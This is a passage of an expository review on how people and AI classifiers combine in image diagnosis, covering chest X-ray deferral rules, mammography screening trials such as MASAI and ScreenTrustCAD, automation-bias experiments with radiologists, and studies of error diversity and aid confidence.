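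Newer models have narrowed the gap with experienced physicians in diagnosing skin lesions. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a comparison involving 652 physicians. A first-generation convolutional network was 56.7% accurate, a newer foundation model (a large model trained on broad data before being adapted to the task) was 72.2% accurate, and physicians with more than ten years of experience were 74.2% accurate. If their errors were independent, a team of an experienced physician and the newer model would have to settle only 53% of disagreements correctly to beat the physician alone. The reported results are for people and models working separately, so whether a team could reach this rate remains to be tested.

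### A deferral rule for chest X-rays

Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, tested a deferral rule on 50 chest X-rays, 20 from patients with pneumonia and 30 from patients without it. They determined the true diagnosis from the original reading, later scans, treatment and recovery. Thirteen radiologists worked in groups of seven and six. Each group judged every image together on an online platform, where each member pulled a shared marker towards one of several probability ranges until it settled, usually within a minute. They could not talk to one another.

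The radiologists were 76% accurate on average as individuals and 84% accurate as groups. The network, CheXMax, was 82% accurate. It gave a probability of pneumonia for each image, and Patel and colleagues counted anything above 4.008% as a positive diagnosis. They had chosen this low threshold to balance missed cases against false alarms on other images.

The rule kept the network's diagnosis unless its probability was between 2.5% and 5.5%, close to the threshold. The radiologist groups decided the 20 images in that range. Both groups read all 50 images, so the results count 100 decisions. The published sensitivities, specificities and counts of agreement are enough to calculate the four outcomes.

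| | Both right | Only the radiologist group right | Only the network right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (40 decisions) | 28 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| No pneumonia (60 decisions) | 43 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| All (100 decisions) | 71 | 13 | 11 | 5 |

Patel and colleagues state that the humans and the model were each right in 12 of their 24 disagreements, but their accuracies of 84% and 82% imply a split of 13 and 11. Resolving every disagreement correctly would give an accuracy of 95%. Kappa is about 0.15, so the humans and the model shared somewhat more errors than chance would produce.

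In the uncertain band, the radiologist groups agreed with the network on 29 of 40 decisions and changed the other 11, correcting 10 and getting one wrong. This raises the number of correct decisions from the network's 82 to 91. The rule followed the right side in 20 of all 24 disagreements (83%), and 54% would have been enough to match the radiologist groups.

All ten corrections removed false alarms. The network had missed pneumonia in four decisions, which came from two X-rays that both groups also missed, and the rule turned one of the network's correct detections into a miss. The combination's sensitivity was therefore slightly lower than the network's, at 87.5% against 90%, while its specificity was higher, at 93.3% against 76.7%. The overall gain in accuracy would be misleading for a hospital that worries most about missed pneumonia.

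The network and the radiologists also differed partly because the network was set to call pneumonia readily, while the radiologists were cautious about calling it. Raising the network's threshold to 5.5% would have lost 4 correct detections and avoided 10 false alarms on these images, giving 88% accuracy with no radiologist involved. A different threshold could therefore account for six of the nine points, although researchers would have to choose it in advance on other images. The radiologists' own contribution was to keep three of the four true cases among the images that the network had weakly called positive.

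The rule saved labour because nobody had to read the other 30 images. Accuracy was between 88% and 92% when the radiologists received 16% to 32% of the images, and it fell back to 84% when they received them all, because the network was usually more accurate than they were on the images where it was confident.

The evidence is thin because all ten corrections come from five X-rays, each counted once per group. The humans worked as a panel of six or seven radiologists, which few hospitals could assemble for an ordinary chest X-ray. Patel and colleagues ask whether this diagnosis needs such an elaborate procedure.

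### Which breast cancers do people and models both miss?

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle difficult cases (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because fewer than ten women in a thousand have cancer, so a reader who cleared everyone would be right more than 99% of the time.

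Breast cancer screening also provides a record of mistakes, which most image tasks lack. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women. Radiologists missed some that were visible, others grew quickly after the screening, and others could not be seen on a mammogram.

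Researchers can run a model on these women's old mammograms to see whether it would have flagged them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of a commercial system this way. The system scores each examination from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers. The table applies these percentages to 100 cancers, 30 of them interval cancers.

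| | Model gives the highest score | Model gives a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists found the cancer at screening (70) | 65 | 5 |
| Interval cancer (30) | 13 | 17 |

If the model's errors were independent of the radiologists', it would have given the highest score to about 79% of each group, and so to 24 of the interval cancers instead of 13. People and the model therefore tend to miss the same cancers, partly because some leave no trace on the image. Even so, the 13 cancers in 100 that only the model flagged would be a large gain if radiologists could act on the flags.

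The older version gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found and to 45.0% of the interval cancers. The update improved the model on cancers that radiologists already detect but not on those they miss. The newer model is better by ordinary measures, but it would correct almost no additional mistakes by radiologists.

A model can give a mammogram a high score without correctly identifying a cancer, because it may mark the wrong part of the breast or respond to tissue that signals a higher risk without showing a tumour. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues ran a model on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. For this reason, they also had two radiologists check whether the model had marked the right place.

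A radiologist must also be able to recognise the cancer once the model has pointed to it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at mammograms from a Swiss programme that preceded 119 interval cancers. They found visible signs in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. If a model correctly flags a mammogram with no visible signs, the radiologist has no visible reason to agree and may reject the correct answer.

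### Screening trials with a model in the workflow

Studies of old scans show what a model would have flagged, but not what radiologists would have done about it. In prospective studies the decisions affect patients, but the designs vary in how separate they keep the radiologist's judgement from the model's.

ScreenTrustCAD added a model to double reading as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the model's result, and that any examination the model scored above a set risk threshold went to the consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had selected it. The researchers found this superior to conventional reading. The design suits the study of error diversity because comparing the three judgements only after all are made can identify the cancers that only the model selected.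 However, it saves no reading time and gives the conference more cases to discuss.

In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, a model scored every mammogram. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists also saw the model's findings as they read. The trial thus combined a deferral rule with the advice setting, but the rule only decided how many radiologists read a scan and never left a scan to the model alone. The control group had standard double reading.

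This workflow cut the radiologists' reading by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper. That amounts to about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2. For most women, MASAI therefore compared reading by one radiologist and a model with reading by two radiologists.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main result for 105,915 women.

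| | Model and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates in the first row come from the position paper. The trial met its goal of showing that the interval cancer rate with the model was not more than 20% higher than without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because the confidence interval includes 1, the trial did not show that the model reduces interval cancers. The model group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

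Sensitivity, the share of all cancers (screen-detected plus interval) that screening found, rose significantly, by 6.7 points. The rise came mostly from additional detections, because screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women while interval cancers fell by only 0.21. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared within the follow-up period. They may be tumours that would have surfaced later, or ones that would never have caused harm. According to the position paper, the first explanation is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

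Other, non-randomised screening studies had similar results. The position paper cites one that detected 17% more cancers with 34% less reading and 32% fewer false positives, and another that detected 18% more cancers. These differences may partly reflect which women were screened with the model or which clinics used it.

MASAI did not measure overlap in errors, because its radiologists made no separate judgement. The trial also cannot separate the effect of sending high-scoring scans to two readers from the effect of showing radiologists what the model had marked. Its interval cancers are failures of the whole team, but not necessarily cases that both members missed. The tumour may have been one that nobody could have seen, one that the model scored low and a single radiologist overlooked, or one that the model flagged and the radiologists dismissed. The overall rates combine all three, although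 only in the last did the team settle a disagreement wrongly.

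## Experiments in which a person decides after seeing the model's answer

Laboratory experiments on advice can record the separate human judgement that the MASAI trial lacked. A participant answers, sees a model's answer and then answers again, and any change shows the effect of the advice. Researchers can also make up the model's answers to choose which cases it gets wrong.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

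Grgić-Hlača and colleagues studied error diversity directly by comparing decision aids that were equally accurate and differed only in which cases they got wrong. They recruited 901 participants online in the United States and gave each one of three tasks. Only one task used images: participants judged whether a person in a photograph was over or under 21. In the other two, they predicted whether a defendant would commit a new crime within two years, based on a short profile, or whether one person on a speed date wanted to see the other again, based on a summary of the date.

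A first group of 305 people answered 50 cases without help, which showed how hard each case was. On average they were right on 72% of the faces in the age task and 59% of the cases in each of the crime and dating tasks. The researchers then built the aids by reversing some of the true answers. A human-like aid was wrong on the cases people most often got wrong, an unlike aid on the cases people most often got right, and a third kind at random. Each kind came in two versions, one as accurate as a majority vote of the first group (76% for age, 60% for crime, 64% for dating) and the other 84% accurate on every task.

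Each of the other 596 participants worked with one aid and always gave an answer before seeing the aid's. For the first 25 cases, they learned after each one whether they and the aid had been right. For the next 25, they got no such feedback, but gained 10 cents for a right final answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

| Aid's mistakes | First answer differed from the aid's | Took opposing advice | Took it when it was right | Took it when it was wrong |
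|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 26% | 43% | 47% | 34% |
| Random | 44% | 31% | 37% | 21% |
| Unlike | 57% | 26% | 36% | 12% |

The last two columns come from adding up the coefficients of a regression that the researchers fitted to the 12,578 disagreements. People were more willing to defer to an aid that made human-like mistakes. But aids whose mistakes were not human-like disagreed with people more than twice as often, so they changed more answers overall, 15% compared with 11% for the human-like aids.

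The regression by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gives some reason to think that similarity affects how well people distinguish good advice from bad, although they conclude that their results do not show this. People took right advice more often than wrong advice by 13 percentage points with human-like aids and by 24 points with unlike ones, and the gap was significantly larger for unlike aids than for random ones. An unlike aid errs only on easy cases, where people have good reason to be sure of their first answer. A human-like aid errs on hard cases, where the few people who first answered correctly probably had little confidence.

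Willingness to accept right advice may also depend more on the cases than on trust in the aid. A human-like aid is right mainly on easy cases, so a person who disagrees with it has often made a slip they can see on a second look. An aid unlike humans is right on all the hardest cases, where the person has to accept an answer that looks wrong. Separating trust from difficulty would require comparing how people responded to different aids that gave the same right advice on the same cases.

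The published figures are enough to estimate how the advice changed accuracy. Averaged over the three tasks, people were 63% accurate alone and the aids were 75% accurate. Each task has two possible answers, so exactly one side is right in every disagreement, and the acceptance rates show how many answers the advice corrected and how many it made wrong.

| Aid's mistakes | Mistakes corrected, per 100 decisions | Right answers lost, per 100 decisions | Final accuracy | Best-case accuracy |
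|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 9 | 2 | 70% | 82% |
| Random | 10 | 3 | 70% | 91% |
| Unlike | 12 | 3 | 73% | 98% |

These estimates match the researchers' results from the raw data. Dissimilar aids raised accuracy slightly more than similar ones, a barely significant difference, but left people significantly further below the best case.

None of the three groups reached the aid's 75% accuracy, so on average participants would have done better by always copying the aid. People working with human-like aids chose correctly in about 52% of disagreements, barely above chance, and would have needed 73% to match the aid. People working with unlike aids chose correctly in about 56% and would have needed 61%. Error diversity helped here mostly by lowering the share of disagreements that people had to resolve correctly to match the aid.

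The kind of aid also affected which mistakes remained. Each kind was wrong on about 25 decisions in 100. With aids that made human-like errors, about 20 of those wrong answers became the final answer, nearly always because the person had initially made the same mistake. Only about 5 became the final answer with aids whose errors were not human-like. People using these aids instead lost accuracy by rejecting correct advice, in about 22 decisions in 100. An aid with human-like errors therefore leaves more errors unnoticed, even though its answers never look absurd.

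Real classifiers probably fall between these extremes. No ordinary model fails on exactly the cases that people find easiest, and the 84% aids were far better than people at two of the tasks. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for the task. But people followed opposing advice less often on faces than on crime predictions, so the averages above probably overstate how often they would follow advice about images.

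### How mistakes on easy and hard cases affect trust

Participants also estimated the accuracy of the human-like aids at 74%, the random ones at 72% and the human-unlike ones at 68%, although the actual accuracy of all three types averaged 75%. They found the human-unlike aids less useful and less predictable.

People may misjudge accuracy partly because they do not notice every mistake. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, tested this with sentences that described either a laptop or a jacket. Each set of 30 had ten easy sentences, which every earlier reader had classified correctly, ten difficult ones, which 70% to 80% of readers had classified correctly, and ten on which readers did about as well as guessing. Three invented classifiers each made eight mistakes, all within one of these groups, so each was 73% accurate. For each classifier, 45 people judged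 whether each label was correct and then estimated how many were.

| Where the classifier made its mistakes | Accuracy that people perceived | Share of its wrong labels that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 66% | at least 1% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | at least 47% |
| Sentences that people could only guess | 78% | at least 59% |

The last column gives the lowest possible share, calculated from how often people agreed with the labels and assuming they accepted every correct one. Several participants said they went along with the label when in doubt. They got no feedback, so a mistake on an ambiguous sentence looked like a reasonable answer.

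Feedback should remove this effect, since it reveals every mistake. Participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment received feedback for half of it and still rated dissimilar aids lower, so they may also have given more weight to mistakes they found obvious. Earlier work on object detectors is consistent with this explanation. According to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people distrust detectors and underestimate their reliability when the detectors fail on images that look easy.

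A recent experiment, however, did not find that failures on simple tasks put people off using an AI tool more overall than failures on complex ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use it on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward for success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid clearly less after failures on simple diagrams than on complex ones, and only when the tool had failed five times.

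The two results are easier to reconcile if people lower their opinion of an aid more than they change their behaviour. In the diagram study, failures on simple diagrams reduced what people expected AI to do for them, even though their bids hardly changed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that what matters may be whether people can tell where a tool fails. In their study, the AI's failures followed the complexity of the diagram, which anyone can see.

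Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, build the loss of trust into a model of how people use advice. A person who is confident about an image keeps their own answer. On the other images, the person takes the aid's answer with probability r:

r = 1 − (share of confident images on which the aid disagrees with the person)

Suppose a person is confident on 60 of 100 images and gets 57 of those 60 right. On the other 40, the person is 55% accurate and the aid is 80% accurate. If the aid disagrees with the person on 5% of the confident images, r (the share of hard images on which the person follows the aid) is 0.95, and the team gets about 88.5 images right. If it disagrees on 40% of them, r is 0.6 and the team gets 85. The aid is equally accurate on the hard images in both cases, but the person follows it less often in the second.

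Amin and colleagues assumed this rule and used it to calculate their team results from recorded human accuracy and confidence. They did not show people the advice. The results of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest a weaker effect. The unlike aids contradicted people on easy cases far more often than the random ones did, but people followed correct advice from the two about equally often, 36% and 37% of the time.

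### Noisy photographs with the advice in view

People did much better in an experiment with pictures of everyday objects. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) had 132 people sort 256 ImageNet photographs into the same 16 categories as in the pooling experiment. They distorted the photographs with phase noise at eight strengths, from none to shifts of up to 170 degrees. Each participant had help from one of three versions of the network VGG-19, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate.

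Participants saw the network's advice from the start, as a grid of the 16 categories next to the photograph. The higher the network's probability for a category, the darker green its shading. If the probability was split between "cat" and "dog", both were pale green. Participants chose a category and a low, medium or high confidence level, and then saw the correct answer. Every 48 photographs with advice were followed by 16 without, to measure unaided accuracy.

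Advice improved people's accuracy with all three networks, including the one that was less accurate than people. With that network, people with advice were more accurate than either people or the network alone. With the two better networks, the accuracy of people with advice was closer to the network's own. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also calculated the best possible performance and found that people came close to it. They concluded that participants did not show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation too readily. On photographs where people had little confidence, the network was often wrong too, and people with advice were much more accurate than the network.

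This contrasts sharply with the chance-level performance above, and the researchers give three likely reasons. Almost everyone is an expert at recognising cats and chairs, and therefore knows when they are unsure. Stating their confidence may have made participants think about how much they knew. Feedback after every photograph also let them learn when the network was reliable. The grid may have helped too, because it showed near misses. A participant who saw two pale categories and could make out an ear had more information than a single label would have given.

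The researchers did not record people's answers before showing them the model's advice. Their measure of how close people came to the best case is therefore less exact than in experiments that do, and they could not count how often advice led someone to change a right answer to a wrong one. They accepted this because they wanted a realistic setup, in which the advice appears with the task. They also excluded anyone who classified fewer than four of five noisy photographs correctly in a quiz, which removed careless participants but probably also some who were poor at the task.

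### Confidence that shows when the aid is wrong

People can use an aid's confidence to decide which of its answers to doubt. In *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much this matters by varying the quality of the confidence while keeping accuracy the same. They measured quality by AUC, here the probability that the aid is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. At an AUC of 0.5, the confidence doesn't help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUC differs from calibration. An aid that is always 66% confident and is right 66% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people find its mistakes.

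They first worked out what an ideal user would gain. Suppose the person is right with probability c on every image, and the aid is right with probability θ. The person should follow the aid only when its confidence is high enough that it is more likely than the person to be right. The resulting accuracy is

accuracy = c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)], with r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2

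Here logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier, and d is the difference between the aid's average confidence when right and when wrong, measured on a logit scale in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a d of about 1, and 0.99 to about 3.3. The first part of the formula covers the images on which the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers those on which the person follows the aid and the aid is right.

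In the experiment, 110 participants watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most common. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the aid's answer and confidence, could change their own, and then learned the correct answer. Each participant did this 100 times with one of five aids. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to each group's accuracy before advice.

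| Aid's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

With the four equally accurate aids, the team's gain over its better member rose from one point to twelve as the aid's confidence became more informative. The 55% aid was less accurate than its average user, yet people reached 78% with it, more than with any of the 66% aids except the one whose confidence was just as informative. People came within about four points of the formula with every aid, so they evidently understood what the confidence meant.

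The formula assumes that the person is equally likely to be right on every image, so someone who knows which of their own answers are guesses could do better than it predicts. More importantly, an AUC of 0.99 means that the aid almost always signals its own mistakes, which no real classifier can be expected to do on difficult photographs. The more realistic AUCs of 0.76 and 0.89 gave gains of three and seven points over the aid alone. The task was also simpler than recognising objects or tumours, and participants saw the correct answer after every trial.

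In the Gaussian model, pooling requires informative confidence, and this experiment shows the same for people who take advice. A team choosing between classifiers should therefore compare how informative each classifier's confidence is, as well as its accuracy and error overlap.

### What 106 experiments show on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* pooled results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. Vaccaro and colleagues extracted 370 comparisons and expressed each as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

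| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against its better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Advice usually helped people, but the average team did worse than its better member would have done alone. For tasks in which participants created something, such as a text or an image, the average was positive (0.19) but not significantly different from zero. Results varied widely between experiments, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular team. The last two rows are the most informative, and show that teams gained when the person was the better member and lost when the AI was.

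Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. That may be true, but some of the pattern would appear even if people were equally good at this in both situations. People tend to keep their own answers, which protects stronger judges from bad advice but also keeps weaker judges from using good advice. For example, people accepted advice from the random aids 37% of the time when it was right and 21% when it was wrong. Assuming independent errors and a task with two labels, if the person is 80% accurate and the aid 70%, only the aid is right on 14 images in 100 and only the person on 24. At those acceptance rates, advice corrects about 5.2 answers and spoils about 5.0, so the team reaches 80.1%, just above the person alone. If the accuracies are swapped, advice corrects 8.9 answers and spoils 2.9, so the team reaches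 76%, six points above the person and four below the aid.

The meta-analysis also found that neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its answers made a significant difference. This seems to conflict with the experiment on coloured dots, but Vaccaro and colleagues recorded only whether an experiment showed confidence, not how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Confidence with an AUC near 0.5 would not help. Participants also need a chance to learn how often the AI is right at a given level of confidence.

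In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten told participants the right answers in at least some conditions. The typical study had a single session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback. Comparisons with feedback averaged a g of 0.12, and those without averaged −0.17. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues call the overall difference tentative, since its interval runs from −0.01 to 0.69. None of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so the tasks with feedback may have been easier for teams. The strong result on noisy photographs and the weak one on faces, crimes and dates fit the idea that feedback helps, though those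 two experiments differ in many other ways.

### Why advice gains less than pooling

Pooling rules are fitted to labelled images to set each member's weight, while an advised person has to guess how much weight to give the aid's answer and their own, often after a few dozen cases. The experiments above suggest that people can learn this when they see the right answers and the aid's confidence is informative. Most experiments, including some recent ones, do not give them the chance. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants tell two species of sparrow apart with an AI's label under each picture. They see three examples of each species and judge ten birds without feedback.

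Another difference is that the person who settles the disagreement also gave one of the two answers. If someone mistakes a truck for a car because of its outline, they will judge the model's "truck" by the same misleading outline, and it will look wrong. A pooling rule doesn't favor the person's first answer and can overrule the person as easily as the model. Diverse errors are therefore harder to use in the advice setting, because the additional right answers the model provides are mostly on images where those answers look wrong to the person.

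People also vary in how much effort they put in. Unlike applying a pooling rule, checking a model's answer takes attention, and someone who is paid the same either way may not bother. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), 180 people classified the noisy photographs from the pooling experiment under different pay schemes. One scheme offered a bonus only for images on which the aid's calibrated confidence was low, so that people would concentrate where they were most likely to help. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used the same photographs, at the two highest noise levels and with VGG-19's predictions as advice, to study whether concern about how they look to others at work keeps people from using AI.

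Comparisons between pooling and advice also favour pooling somewhat, because researchers fit pooling rules on labelled images that people receiving advice rarely get to study. The fairest comparison would record people's first answers, show them the model's, and apply a pooling rule to the same first answers, with the rule fitted on only as many labelled images as the participants had seen. The estimates for faces, crimes and dates come close to this test with the simplest possible rule, always taking the aid's answer, which was 75% accurate, while people with advice reached 70% to 73%.

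## Model errors that people fail to notice

A wrong model answer can become the team's answer in three ways. The person may make the same mistake, so the two agree and nothing prompts a second look. The person may reach the right answer alone but then defer to the model. Or nobody may look at the image, because a rule assigns it to the model.

When a person and a model make more diverse errors, they share fewer mistakes, but the person also has more chances to abandon a right answer for the model's wrong one. Suppose a person and a model are each 90% accurate on the same 1,000 images. The model's 100 mistakes then divide as follows.

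| | Identical errors | Independent errors | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model mistakes that the person shares | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Model mistakes that the person would have avoided alone | 0 | 90 | 100 |

In the endoscopy data, endoscopists were less likely to reject the tool's mistakes when they had made the same mistakes themselves. The tool was wrong in about 2,870 of the 10,580 judgements. In about 1,375 of these, the endoscopist had made the same mistake, and some 1,130 (82%) stayed wrong. In the other 1,490 or so, the endoscopist had been right but switched to the tool's wrong answer in 540 (36%). Shared mistakes therefore made up about two thirds of the tool's errors that went uncorrected. At these rates, fewer errors would go uncorrected with an equally accurate tool that made more of its mistakes on images endoscopists get right, although endoscopists might not treat its advice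 in the same way.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Experiments with radiologists show that specialists readily follow wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

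| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced radiologist thus rated only two or three of the 12 mammograms correctly. Readers would probably have misjudged some of the 12 without the wrong suggestions, since they reached only about 80% even with right ones. But unless those 12 were much harder than the rest, that explains only a small part of the 60-point gap between mammograms with right suggestions and those with wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the system was simulated and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

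In a newer experiment, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases unaided and, six weeks later, read them again with commercial software that marks suspicious regions. Comparing the two readings can separate mistakes that people share with the software from those they make by deferring to it. On the 14 cancers the software failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Out of 100 such readings, roughly 29 would have been misses anyway, and about 32 more came with the software in use. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second on these cases, 0.44 against 0.47, which fits a less thorough search.

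The software's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 mammograms without cancer that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the software. The readers had wrongly flagged most of these cases when reading alone, so they and the software largely made the same mistakes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false alarm unaided and two did so with the software. The software's three marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and such low scores may have reassured the readers. Readers may instead have recalled fewer women overall in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The design can't rule this out because the unaided round always came first.

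False alarms can also mislead people, especially inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, ten of which contained a false AI finding. The inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked spots as certainly clear when working alone, but 23% when they could see the AI's marks. The very experienced readers gave that rating to 63% both times.

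The same software raised the inexperienced readers' sensitivity to real aneurysms from 69% to 100%, so a tool can add errors and still be worth having. Two of the nine radiologists also said they would feel compelled by possible legal consequences to follow up a marked finding they doubted. Teaching people to spot the model's mistakes would not stop errors that pass in this way, because the radiologists already suspect them.

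Training also protected readers in an experiment by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents read written reports of invented breast cases, without images, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, the share of correct management decisions fell from 77% to 45% among residents in their first three years, but only from 91% to 89% among those in their last two. Experience gave little protection, however, to the screening readers in the study by Taib and colleagues. One reason may be that an expert can examine and dismiss a spot the software wrongly marks, but has no such prompt to look at a cancer it leaves unmarked.

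### Answering before seeing the model's answer

People who answer first can compare their own answer with the model's. This probably helped people in the experiment with equally accurate aids reject most of the wrong advice on easy cases.

Answering before seeing the model's output seems to help much less when the model's mistake is subtle. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers made 30% of the AI's recommendations wrong but plausible by shifting them one category. The radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when it appeared before their own decision. When it appeared afterwards, they changed a correct first reading to match it in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

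The two rates may not measure quite the same thing. The first can include readers who would have chosen the AI's wrong category without seeing its advice, while the second counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one. If so, answering first protected these radiologists even less than the two-point difference suggests. Both rates halved, to about 17%, when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI's output. Practice may explain part of that reduction, because the session with heatmaps was the third time each radiologist had read the same images.

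In a simulation of double reading, second readers also corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when the mistakes resembled ones a radiologist might make. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave second readers the marks of a first reader, which was either a radiologist or an AI system. The second readers removed 63% of the AI's false marks on macrocalcifications, which are coarse and usually harmless calcium deposits. They removed 46% of those on benign microcalcifications and 21% of those on benign masses, which can look like tumours.

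Second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first reading when it came from the AI, and they corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or a machine. But the final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because at the chosen threshold the AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists. The second readers also dismissed 13 correct AI findings. One researcher is affiliated with the company that makes the software.

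People who more readily reject a model's wrong answers may also reject more of its right ones. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, where software served as an independent third reader, clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, according to the trade news site DOTmed. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers saw both too much agreement with wrong flags and too little with right ones.

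### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also give way to a wrong answer while weighing the evidence with care, if they don't realise that the model has relied on the same evidence as they have. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe this with a model of a person choosing between two labels. Each member holds a number of cues, and each cue pushes towards one label by some amount. The amounts are log-odds, so they add up, and a total of zero means that the two labels are equally likely. A person who ignores the overlap simply adds the two totals:

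combined evidence = person's evidence + trust × model's evidence

A trust of 1 takes the model's evidence at face value, and a lower value discounts it.

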